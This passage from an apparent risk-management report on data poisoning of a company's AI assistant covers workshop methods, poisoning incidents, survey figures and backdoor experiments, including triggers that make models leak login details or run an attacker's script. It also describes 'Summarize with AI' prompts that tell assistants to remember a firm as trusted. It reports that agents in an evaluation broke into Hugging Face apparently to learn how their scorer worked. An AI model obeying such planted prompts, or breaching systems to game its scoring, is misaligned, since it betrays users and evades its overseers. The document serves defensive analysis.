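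The analysis took 37 minutes on average. Two of the organisation's leaders judged the results together and accepted the threats that 23 of the 25 participants had described. They rejected an invented entry that the researchers had added to check their attention. The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. They considered 33% of these new, 31% improvements on existing measures and 36% already in place. Over the next 120 days, the measures the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to fixes for three weaknesses in public web servers.

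Results from system logs are much better evidence than participants' opinions, and few studies of risk workshops have such data. But the study had no comparison group, and the same 25 people might have suggested many of the same measures after an hour of thinking about their jobs without any method. The leaders could judge only the threats that participants had listed, so the study doesn't show how many the whole group missed. The benefits were also of a kind that logs record, such as blocked intrusions. They may not extend to cases like a supplier uploading slanted product sheets through his own account, where there is no intrusion to block.

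Participants in this study had their lesson in groups but did their analysis in individual sessions. People sometimes cite the study in support of workshops, but it supports structured interviews more directly. The wholesaler also has other good reasons to interview people before the workshop.

The study also offers some of the best evidence for inviting people from different departments. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a technical tool such as a firewall or server as their central asset. Four of the six people in support roles chose something less tangible, such as funding, policies or relationships with other agencies. An administrative assistant recognised the danger of a wiki and a shared drive that were open to far too many people. An organisation might later collect training data from places like these, which a larger group of technicians might never have mentioned.

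### Not knowing the attack and not knowing the data

A participant can fail to suggest a poisoning scenario because she doesn't know how poisoning works, or because she doesn't know which data her organisation uses for training. The vendor portal's owner had no reason to think uploads could affect an AI model. The security manager understood poisoning but was wrong about the portal files, so he could have written a convincing scenario about the wrong folder.

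*Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University that the UK government published in March 2024, includes interviews with five clients in insurance, banking and media. The interviewers sorted the organisations into two groups: those unaware that they used AI or that this brought security risks, and those that recognised the risks but had nobody with the expertise to assess them. The report adds that some interviewees understood machine learning in general but didn't know the stages of building and running an AI system in enough detail to judge where it was vulnerable.

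Five clients are too few to show how common either problem was, even in early 2024. The distinction is still useful, because an organisation that doesn't know it uses AI can't describe the data behind it. Security specialists can also be uncertain about their own organisation. Before their training in New York, 13 of the 25 participants were unsure which security policies and programmes applied to them.

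A facilitator can explain poisoning in ten minutes with one example, taken from another business so that it doesn't steer the group. Explaining the data supply takes longer, because the facts are in configuration files and contracts, or are known to people who may not be present. Somebody will usually have to find them after the session.

### Improving the workshop

Silent lists have the best evidence behind them, but the facilitator still has to decide whether people should sign them. Diehl and Stroebe's third experiment is a useful guide. It involved 64 students, some of whom expected an individual assessment while others expected the researchers to pool their ideas. Some also believed that judges were listening and that other students would watch a recording. Students who worked alone produced the following numbers of ideas, counted in sets of four:

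| | Individual assessment | Pooled assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No judges | 102 | 82 |
| Judges and a recording | 66 | 78 |

When the researchers could identify each person's work, people seemed to try harder if there were no judges and to hold back if there were. Each figure comes from only two sets of four students, so this is weak evidence. It suggests a compromise for the wholesaler, where a head of department may act as a judge even if she doesn't mean to. The facilitator can collect signed lists, so that everyone knows she will notice a blank one, and then read the entries out without names.

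Experts may also discourage others from speaking. Diehl and Stroebe describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told some participants that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before. Those groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members said they were more reluctant to speak. A warehouse clerk on a team with three model engineers could feel the same reluctance. Collecting the lists before the introductions would help, because a clerk who has already written down "anyone can rename the load-rating files" is less likely to decide it isn't worth mentioning.

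Prompts can make an open question easier to answer. In two laboratory experiments, Schooler, at the University of Pittsburgh, found that individuals searched more widely than groups when a problem was ill-structured, but that groups did equally well when the problem had a clear structure and a constrained solution. "How could someone poison our assistant?" is very ill-structured, whereas "Who could add a file to the vendor portal in the six weeks before the training run?" has a limited set of answers that somebody in the room can check. Asking questions like the second one for every entry point should therefore make group discussion less wasteful, although Schooler's experiments did not involve AI. The fault-tree results suggest adding a blank row to the map and having the group try to fill it before moving on.

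Many teams also invite an outsider to argue the attacker's side. None of these experiments included one, so the case for inviting her rests on common sense. She can correct participants who don't know how poisoning works, and she has no reason to spare the feelings of the pipeline's designer. For example, when the portal's owner says that suppliers have nothing to gain from uploading rubbish, she can ask what they could gain from uploading data chosen to influence the model. She knows even less about the company's data than the security manager does, so she should ask questions and let the data engineer answer them. She should also join after the silent writing, because people may write down fewer ideas if they think a specialist is judging them.

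### Lists drafted by language models

A team can ask a language model for a list of poisoning scenarios and have forty within a minute. People on the team may be tempted to judge such a list by its length, or by how professional it looks. Two other measures matter more. A false threat is a scenario that fails when somebody traces it, for example because the company never trains on the ratings that the attacker is supposed to corrupt. A missed threat is a plausible scenario that the list leaves out. If $L$ is the set of scenarios on the list and $P$ the set of all plausible ones, then

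$$\text{false share} = \frac{|L \setminus P|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{missed share} = \frac{|P \setminus L|}{|P|},$$

where $|L \setminus P|$ is the number of scenarios that are on the list but not plausible, and $|P \setminus L|$ the number that are plausible but not on the list.

Suppose the wholesaler's staff write 18 scenarios, of which 11 survive tracing, and a language model given a description of the company writes 40, of which 12 survive. If six of the surviving scenarios are on both lists, the company knows of 17 plausible scenarios in all.

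| | Scenarios listed | Plausible | False share | Missed, out of the 17 known | Missed, out of an estimated 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 18 | 11 | 39% | 35% | 50% |
| Language model | 40 | 12 | 70% | 29% | 45% |

The last column uses the fish-counting formula, which gives $11 \times 12 / 6 = 22$. The staff and the model can overlook the same scenario, so comparing only their lists will make both look better than they are. The two methods might also fail in different ways. A language model may list every textbook attack but can't account for the pallet contract being up for renewal in the autumn unless someone includes that in the prompt. The staff know about the contract but may never have heard of a backdoor.

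The data engineer would also need more than four and a half hours to rule out the 28 false threats on the model's list, at ten minutes each. The facilitator should hold back the model's list until people have finished their own, because a long and tidy list is likely to persuade them that nothing is missing, as the shortened fault tree did. She should also use a different model from the assistant that the team is assessing. If somebody has already poisoned the assistant, its list can't be relied on to include that attack.

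A team that uses an outside service for this should be careful about what it puts in the prompt, because a complete map of unreviewed folders, with training dates, would show an attacker where and when to plant poisoned data. The team can replace supplier and folder names with codes and leave out the dates without making the scenarios much worse.

### A trial on poisoning scenarios

To test whether workshops find the poisoning scenarios that matter, researchers would need a company whose weaknesses they already knew, and they could invent one. Each participant would play a role, such as buyer, portal owner or data engineer, and receive only the facts that a person in that role would know. The researchers would build in ten workable ways to poison the model. A participant in the right role could spot any of the first five alone, but finding each of the other five would require facts from two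 or three roles. The researchers would also include some routes that would not work, such as a rating button whose results nobody uses.

Teams of six, assigned at random, would then work in one of three ways for the same length of time. Some teams would talk from the start. In others, members would write lists alone for the researchers to merge, or write alone and then trace the ideas together. A language model with the same documents could provide a fourth set of lists. Judges who didn't know which method had produced a list would count the workable routes in it and the unworkable ones presented as threats.

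The five routes that need facts from several people matter most, because the brainstorming experiments suggest that people working alone would do well on routes visible to a single role. If teams that traced ideas together did no better on those five than merged lists, the main argument for holding a workshop would be much weaker, and the wholesaler could send out a questionnaire instead, saving everyone half a day.

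Such a trial would have to be fairly large, because the thing to count is teams, not people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

teams, where $\delta$ is the difference that matters and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of teams' scores. If scores have a standard deviation of two routes, and the researchers want to detect a difference of two, each method needs 16 teams. Three methods with six people per team would take 288 people. Diehl and Stroebe managed with three groups per condition because waiting had such a large effect, and a trial of tracing may not be so lucky.

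An invented company would leave out much of what real insiders know, such as which checks people skip in a busy week. The wholesaler can partly fill that gap by running a test after its next workshop. It can send marked records through every folder and form open to outsiders, then count how many reach the training set by a route that nobody in the workshop listed.

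## What do recorded incidents show about poisoning?

A board that reads the pallet scenario will ask whether this has ever happened to anyone. The answer also matters to people who start with threat intelligence, because they rank scenarios by what attackers have already done. Articles on data poisoning tend to repeat the same few cases, some of which have little to do with training data. *Subverting AI's Intellect* (Sudhakar, 2024) gives three "real-world examples": an offensive chatbot, an attempt to skew a spam filter, and a study which found that fake traffic signs can deceive self-driving cars. The third is research rather than an incident, and the signs fool a model that has already been trained.

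A case fully supports a scenario like the wholesaler's only if somebody deliberately changed data, a model trained on that data, and a loss followed. As of December 2026, no public case appears to meet all three conditions for a company's shared language model.

| Episode | Who did it | Did training data change? | Proven harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Twitter users | Probably, to an unknown extent | Offensive posts; Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
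| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Spammers | They sent false reports to the filter | None shown |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Yes, in a shared store of malware samples | Mislabelled files |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern, according to the company | Not established | Disruption to a research project |
| Pravda network | Operators of pro-Russian websites | Not established | Chatbots cite the sites |
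| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents run by OpenAI | No sign of it | A break-in |
| Assistants' memory, 2026 | 31 companies promoting themselves | No | None shown |
| Activist campaigns, 2026 | Artists and opponents of AI | Intended, not established | None shown |

### Systems that learn from the public

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations with Twitter users. Within a day, users had it posting racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the case as poisoning, which is fair to the extent that Tay learned from what people wrote to it. But some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which a chatbot can do without learning anything. The posts were public, but outsiders can't tell how many of them resulted from training.

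The Gmail case is a clearer example of training-data poisoning. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to teach the spam filter to let spam through. They did this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. The motive is obvious, the method needs only a button that every user has, and the account comes from the company that held the logs. However, Bursztein and Sudhakar both describe attempts, and neither shows that the filter got worse. At the wholesaler, the closest parallel would be an attack through the rating button, if the ratings are used in training.

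VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files, and security companies use its collection to improve their detectors. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed a surge in samples from one ransomware family. Somebody had run an original file through a tool that rewrites a program's code and uploaded the many variants it produced. Some of the variants would not run, yet several security companies labelled them as ransomware. ATLAS classifies this as poisoning of the data behind those companies' detectors. The uploads and the wrong labels are well documented, but the culprit, the motive and any effect on customers are not.

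Specialists found the bad data in the Gmail and VirusTotal cases because they were monitoring what came in. A company that never checks the data in its vendor portal would have missed both. The public record therefore over-represents organisations that monitor their incoming data, which are probably the hardest to poison.

### An accused intern and a break-in

In October 2024, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected, and it denied online rumours that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued him for about $1.1 million. This is a case of alleged insider sabotage. The public allegations mostly concerned code and training jobs, and nobody has established that he changed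 any training data.

The ByteDance incident is still useful for the "actor" part of a scenario. If the company's account is right, a junior person with ordinary access damaged training for some time before he was stopped, which makes the wholesaler's dismissed clerk look more plausible. The scenario's method would need separate evidence, because someone who can edit training code has far more power than someone who can relabel expense claims.

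Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that other companies download, so an attacker who controlled it could in principle poison models at thousands of organisations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They could do that without corrupting data, and no altered dataset or model appears to have come to light. The break-in is therefore evidence only that intruders can reach a platform many companies trust. A customer who downloaded files before July and kept their hashes can check in a few minutes whether the current versions match.

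### Content planted for AI systems to find

The Pravda network consists of websites and social media accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov reports two pieces of research on it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite web addresses associated with the network.

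Those citations show that the network's material reaches users, but not that any model trained on it. A chatbot that cites a page has usually just looked it up, which would make this retrieval poisoning. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish the two. If the false claims persist, the model probably learned them in training, though possibly from other sites that repeated them. The distinction matters to the wholesaler because an assistant that never searches the web would be safe from this kind of retrieval poisoning, but its supplier's pre-training data could still contain the same pages.

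Activists announce what they are trying to do, but their effect on models is harder to prove. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the internet with misleading material so that future models learn from it. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make changes to their pictures that people barely notice but that make the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from. This is attempted training-data poisoning, but TechRadar names no model that it has damaged and points out that AI companies filter their data. TechRadar considers hospitals, banks and government agencies more attractive targets because their systems often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The same could be said of a vendor portal, but the activists described have shown no interest in one.

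#### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft (2026) reports the real cases most similar to the pallet supplier's. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to make an assistant favour a particular company. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in fields such as finance, health, legal services and marketing, including one that sold security products.

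A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or in an email. The button is a link that opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction in its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including one whose makers advertise it as a "growth hack". With these tools, a company can use the technique by doing little more than installing a website plugin.

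The links Microsoft collected are strong evidence that companies tried this, but the evidence that it worked is much weaker. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is explicitly hypothetical. The technique also didn't change any training data. Microsoft classifies it as memory poisoning and prompt injection, and a user can undo it by deleting the stored note.

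Second-hand accounts of the report can lose such details. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, gives the number involved as "over 50 companies". That figure is apparently the number of prompts, and the entry carries a note that AI generated its text. An analyst who relied on it would overstate the number of companies by more than half.

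The report supports the aim in the wholesaler's pallet scenario better than any other recorded case, because it shows that 31 ordinary companies were willing to manipulate assistants in their own favour, and to do it in writing. It does not support the scenario's method, which is planting files in a fine-tuning set. The security manager can also search incoming email for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", as Microsoft recommends.

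### What the surveys asked

Training-data poisoning of companies looks very rare in the incident record but more common in surveys. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of respondents' organisations had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year. Its publisher, IO, sells software for managing compliance with security standards, including one for AI. IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) reports that 13% of organisations had an incident involving an AI model or application that led to a breach, and that 15% of those mentioned data poisoning. Multiplying the two gives about 2% of the whole sample.

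| | IO, 2025 | IBM, 2025 | IBM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,001 security managers, UK and US | 600 organisations that had suffered a breach | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach |
| Period | The 12 months before July–August 2025 | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Fieldwork | Censuswide | Ponemon Institute | Ponemon Institute |
| Breach involving an AI model or application | Not comparable | 13% | 21% |
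| Poisoning, share of whole sample | 26% | About 2% | No figure in the published summaries |

According to Muncaster, IO asked respondents to choose from a list the kinds of security incident, if any, that their business had suffered over the past year. IBM put its poisoning question only to organisations that had had an AI incident, and they could also give more than one answer. These organisations were 13% of the 600 breached organisations, or 78, and the 15% of them that reported poisoning comes to about 12. With so few, a handful of mistaken answers in either direction would change the result considerably. Another 8% of the breached organisations were unsure whether their breach had involved AI.

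For the following year, IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations had suffered a breach aimed at an AI model or application. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the figure at 21% and lists poisoning among the most expensive kinds of these breaches. Neither gives the share that involved poisoning, so the increase from 13% to 21% doesn't show that poisoning increased.

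### How 26% and 2% could both come out

The two studies cover different organisations, which should make the gap between their results smaller. Every organisation in IBM's sample had already suffered a breach, so the sample should contain more victims of poisoning than a general one, but it contained only a thirteenth as many.

The definition of an incident explains more of IBM's low figure. IBM starts from data breaches, in which somebody obtains or exposes information. If the pallet supplier's sheets skewed the assistant's answers for nine months, they would expose nothing, so the wholesaler would have no breach to report and the poisoning would not put it in IBM's sample. IBM's 2% therefore probably misses the kind of poisoning that most threatens an organisation-wide model.

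IO's question allows errors in the other direction. As printed, it doesn't define poisoning. The press release from IO (2025) defines it as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, but respondents could also have had in mind a manipulated prompt, a false document in a search index, a failed attempt or a batch of bad data that nobody planted. Some may have ticked the box because they had just read about poisoning. The size of the sample doesn't prevent such errors, which are a bigger concern than chance variation. If the 3,001 respondents were a random sample, chance would move the figure by only about 1.6 percentage points either way.

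Other answers in the same survey give good reason to doubt the poisoning figure. Respondents reported poisoning nearly as often as phishing (30%) and more often than ransomware (19%). According to Muncaster, 71% of the respondents' organisations were fined for a data breach or a data protection violation within a single year. In IBM's sample, where every organisation had suffered a breach, 32% of the breaches led to a fine, although the questions and countries differ slightly. If the answers about fines are too high, the answers about poisoning could be too, because a security manager should find it far easier to know whether the company paid a fine than whether somebody corrupted its training data.

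A little arithmetic shows how large the error would need to be. Suppose that 2% of IO's respondents worked for companies that really had been victims, and that all of them said so. For the total to reach 26%, about a quarter of the others would have had to tick the box wrongly:

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.245 \approx 0.26.$$

That is a high rate of error, though not absurd for an undefined term on a list. It also seems unlikely that so many companies would have recognised real poisoning. Muncaster reports that 86% felt prepared to detect, resist and recover from it, but in IBM's study only 30% of the organisations whose breach involved an AI model had robust checks on their training data. IO's newer figure of 27% for leaders in IT and managed services isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from IO's own survey.

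IBM's figure is likely too low for the poisoning that matters here, and IO's is very likely too high, so neither should go into a risk register as the likelihood of an attack on the wholesaler.

### Easier methods or unnoticed attacks

Confirmed cases may be scarce because attackers have easier ways to get what they want and so rarely poison training data. Or poisoning may be more common than the confirmed cases suggest, because victims don't notice it or don't report it.

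There is decent evidence for the first. In the breaches of AI systems that IBM studied in 2026, the two most common causes were weaknesses in connected software and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) traces many of these breaches to familiar faults in the surrounding systems rather than the models themselves. The security company Sophos finds from its own casework that AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster, and its *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) calls the evidence for entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent". Even memory poisoning, which takes one click, may be uncommon among criminals. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers, not attackers, are behind most of the known examples. That fits Microsoft's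 findings, since the 31 companies in them were marketers.

This explanation works well for someone who wants to steal data or collect a ransom, because he has no reason to wait for a quarterly training run when a badly configured server is open today. It works less well for the pallet supplier, who wants the assistant to prefer his pallets. Stolen data won't do that for him. A "Summarize" button in his newsletter might, and it would take less work than writing sixty product sheets. But the button would affect only the buyers who click it, and only while their assistants keep the note, whereas the sheets could affect every buyer until somebody retrains the model. He also already has permission to upload files, so poisoning would not be difficult for him.

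The second explanation is that companies may not notice poisoning. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want to be paid. In IBM's 2025 study, attackers disclosed 19% of breaches, other outsiders reported 31%, and the victims' own security staff found the remaining half. A poisoner has good reason to keep quiet, and an outsider would seldom see the wholesaler's internal bid comparisons. Detection therefore depends largely on security staff, who mostly don't check training data. Even ordinary breaches took companies an average of 247 days to identify and contain, according to Baker Donelson.

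A victim who does notice a problem may never learn its cause. If the wholesaler's engineers find that the assistant has started giving odd answers about pallets, they may go back to last quarter's version without investigating. A company that does identify the cause may have no legal duty to publish it if no personal data has leaked.

These arguments are good, but supporters of the second tend to overlook that it can explain any shortage of recorded incidents. It would sound equally convincing if nobody had ever poisoned a company's model, so the shortage is worth quantifying.

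### How much silence proves

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst believes, before looking at any reports, that there is a 10% chance that someone poisoned a particular company's model last year. Call this $p$. Let $d$ be the chance that the company would have discovered and reported the attack if it had happened, and assume that nobody reports poisoning that never took place. If the company reports nothing, the chance that someone poisoned its model becomes

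$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

With $d = 5\%$, the result is $0.095/0.995$, or about 9.5%, so the absence of a reported attack lowers the estimate by only half a percentage point. If the company inspected its data carefully and would have reported an attack nine times out of ten, the result would be $0.01/0.91$, or about 1.1%. A wholesaler that doesn't review its portal files therefore has little reason to be reassured by never having noticed an attack.

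Silence from many companies is more informative than silence from one. If IO's 26% were right, about 780 of its 3,001 respondents' organisations would be victims. Suppose that each victim had a 1% chance of becoming a confirmed public case, independently of the others. We would then expect about eight such cases, and the chance of seeing none would be $0.99^{780}$, or about 0.04%. If the true rate were 2%, there would be about 60 victims, and the chance of seeing none would be $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%.

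The lack of recorded cases is therefore strong evidence against a quarter of companies having suffered successful poisoning, but it is compatible with one in fifty. To defend the 26% figure, one has to argue that far fewer than one case in a hundred ever becomes public. If one in a thousand did, the chance of seeing none would rise to 46%. Such secrecy is possible, since companies might all have the same reasons to keep quiet, but it is a strong claim. The two countries surveyed also contain far more companies than answered, which makes an empty record even less likely if the 26% applies to them all.

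### Reports that would settle it

More reports of the present kind wouldn't help much. An incident report becomes useful for poisoning if it answers a few specific questions:

- Which records did someone change, through which entry point, and when?
- Did a training run use those records, or did the system only look them up?
- Did the wrong behaviour disappear when the engineers retrained without them?
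- What did the company lose, and how did it work that out?
- Who noticed, and how?

The third question matters most because its answer comes closest to proving that the planted data caused the behaviour. The company can answer it only if it has kept the training set and an earlier copy of the model. Reports should also include failed attempts, marked as failures, since the Gmail case is useful even without a successful attack.

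Surveys also need better questions. A researcher could first ask whether the organisation trains any model on its own data, then whether anybody inspected that data in the past year, and then what they found. The answer options should separate planted training data from false documents, manipulated memories and honest errors, with an example of each. Telephoning twenty of the respondents who report finding something would show how many can support their answer with details.

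Companies that searched thoroughly for poisoning and found none would be the most informative group, because nobody currently counts them. If 300 companies that train on their own files each inspected a year of training data and none found a planted record, the 95% upper limit on the share of such companies affected would be about 1%, assuming inspections catch every attack. If inspections catch only half of all attacks, the limit doubles to about 2%. A few of the companies could estimate the detection rate by planting harmless marked records and counting how many the inspectors find.

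## Do published poisoning experiments apply to an organisation's own model?

Too few incidents have been confirmed to show how many planted files it takes to change a company's model, so scenario writers have to rely on laboratory experiments. The best-known finding is that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever its size. That number may not apply to the wholesaler's assistant, because the researchers used a different kind of training and gave their imagined attacker a different aim. The wholesaler's account manager, who has sixty product sheets, therefore can't conclude from it that sixty are too few to change the assistant, or that writing another 190 would be enough.

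### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If strength depends on that share, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the same share means more documents. For the largest model in the 250-document study, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used.

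Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

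Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger and several hundred random tokens. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The team gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is higher for more improbable text. An increase of 50 meant the text had clearly degraded.

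The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack still worked when their share was more than 20 times smaller.

The team then took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Models learn from batches of examples and adjust their parameters after each batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when the team put many of them in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

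Their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the wholesaler. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. For a training set of $n$ examples, of which $\beta$ are poisoned, it fitted the results with

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. If success depended only on the share of poisoned examples, the larger set would need 1,700. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could describe the same results, but they also found the pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make that model switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the set held 1,000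 examples or 100,000.

The paper leaves open two questions that matter for scenarios: whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviour takes more data. Anthropic says in its own summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* sensibly concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of the most advanced models a complex way to steal data.

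### Number or share?

The toy model of bid comparisons, which averages its examples, suggests why extra clean data made so little difference. Nobody else uses the made-up trigger, so the planted documents are the only examples on that subject, however much other text there is. The pallet scenario has no trigger, so honest comparisons offset the planted ones. Sixty planted comparisons raise the supplier's average from 0.20 to 0.80 when there are 20 honest ones, but only to 0.22 when there are 2,000. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so the wholesaler can't infer from their result that its honest data on pallets offers no protection.

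Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern for a more harmful backdoor, but with a much higher threshold. In *SilentCall*, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to run commands as an agent. When the system date was in 2026, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's login details to the attacker. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples.

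The share of poisoned examples still affected secrecy. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who plants too many poisoned examples therefore risks detection.

More clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but fine-tuning on such data can sometimes pass a trait to another copy of the model. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

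Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, the pull towards German is $a$ if the prompt is a number task, plus $b$ if it mentions Michael. The poisoned lists always have both features, so they fix only the sum, $a + b = 1$, and $a$ can be close to 1 with $b$ close to 0. The clean lists are number tasks without the German trait, which pushes $a$ towards 0 and $b$ towards 1. When Michael later asks for a short story, the prompt is not a number task, so the pull is just $b$.

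The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. In experiments with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals without the trigger, which may have strengthened that attack. At the wholesaler, honest comparisons of other firms might teach the assistant to use the glowing tone only for one supplier. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to run any dose test with the full training set, since planted sheets tested alone can look harmless.

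*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason not to treat 250 poisoned documents as a general threshold. The researchers planted documents in pre-training data to make an agent download and run an attacker's script, then trained the models through three more stages on clean data. The attack never succeeded with 250 documents.

The comparison with the gibberish study is not quite fair, because the agent study used much shorter documents. Based on the shares it reports, 250 of them come to about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the gibberish study. Its runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a better match. In those runs, the agent still produced the malicious command on fewer than 2% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

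Hu and colleagues had far more success when they poisoned 0.1% of the data, or roughly half a million documents. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of all individual tries. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, it did so on 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of individual tries.

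Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poisoned share of the training data predicts the results of their smaller runs well. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, while the poisoned share fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%. Each figure comes from a single run, and their repeated runs differed widely, so chance may explain much of the difference between models.

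The poisoned share of the training data seems to matter most when an attacker wants to make the whole model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as $C\epsilon^a$, where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. The dismissed clerk who wants to ruin the sorting of expense claims would therefore have to poison more claims if the company had more of them. For a backdoor with an unusual trigger, the number of poisoned examples is a better starting point than the share, but in the experiments that number varies widely with the attacker's aim.

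### Getting text into a supplier's data

Souly and colleagues put the planted documents into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had already studied whether an outsider could do so. Their findings prompted much of the later concern about web data, and the Australian guidance repeats their estimates about lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots.

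For the well-known sum of $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets of captioned images. The attacker could have replaced the images but not the captions, whereas the earlier attack that suggested 0.01% was enough involved changing both. The $60 is therefore a good estimate of the cost of access but a poor estimate of the cost of a successful attack, and it doesn't apply to text datasets.

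Some defences have since improved. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted hashes to detect later changes. The researchers also supplied a fix for the most popular download tool. Like a signature on a portal file, a hash doesn't help if the file was already misleading when the maintainer listed it.

Attackers may also have a simpler route, which is to post in comment sections and other places where anyone can add text to somebody else's website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, call pages with third-party content a "possible vector" and develop a way to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. They criticise earlier work for ignoring the effect of filtering.

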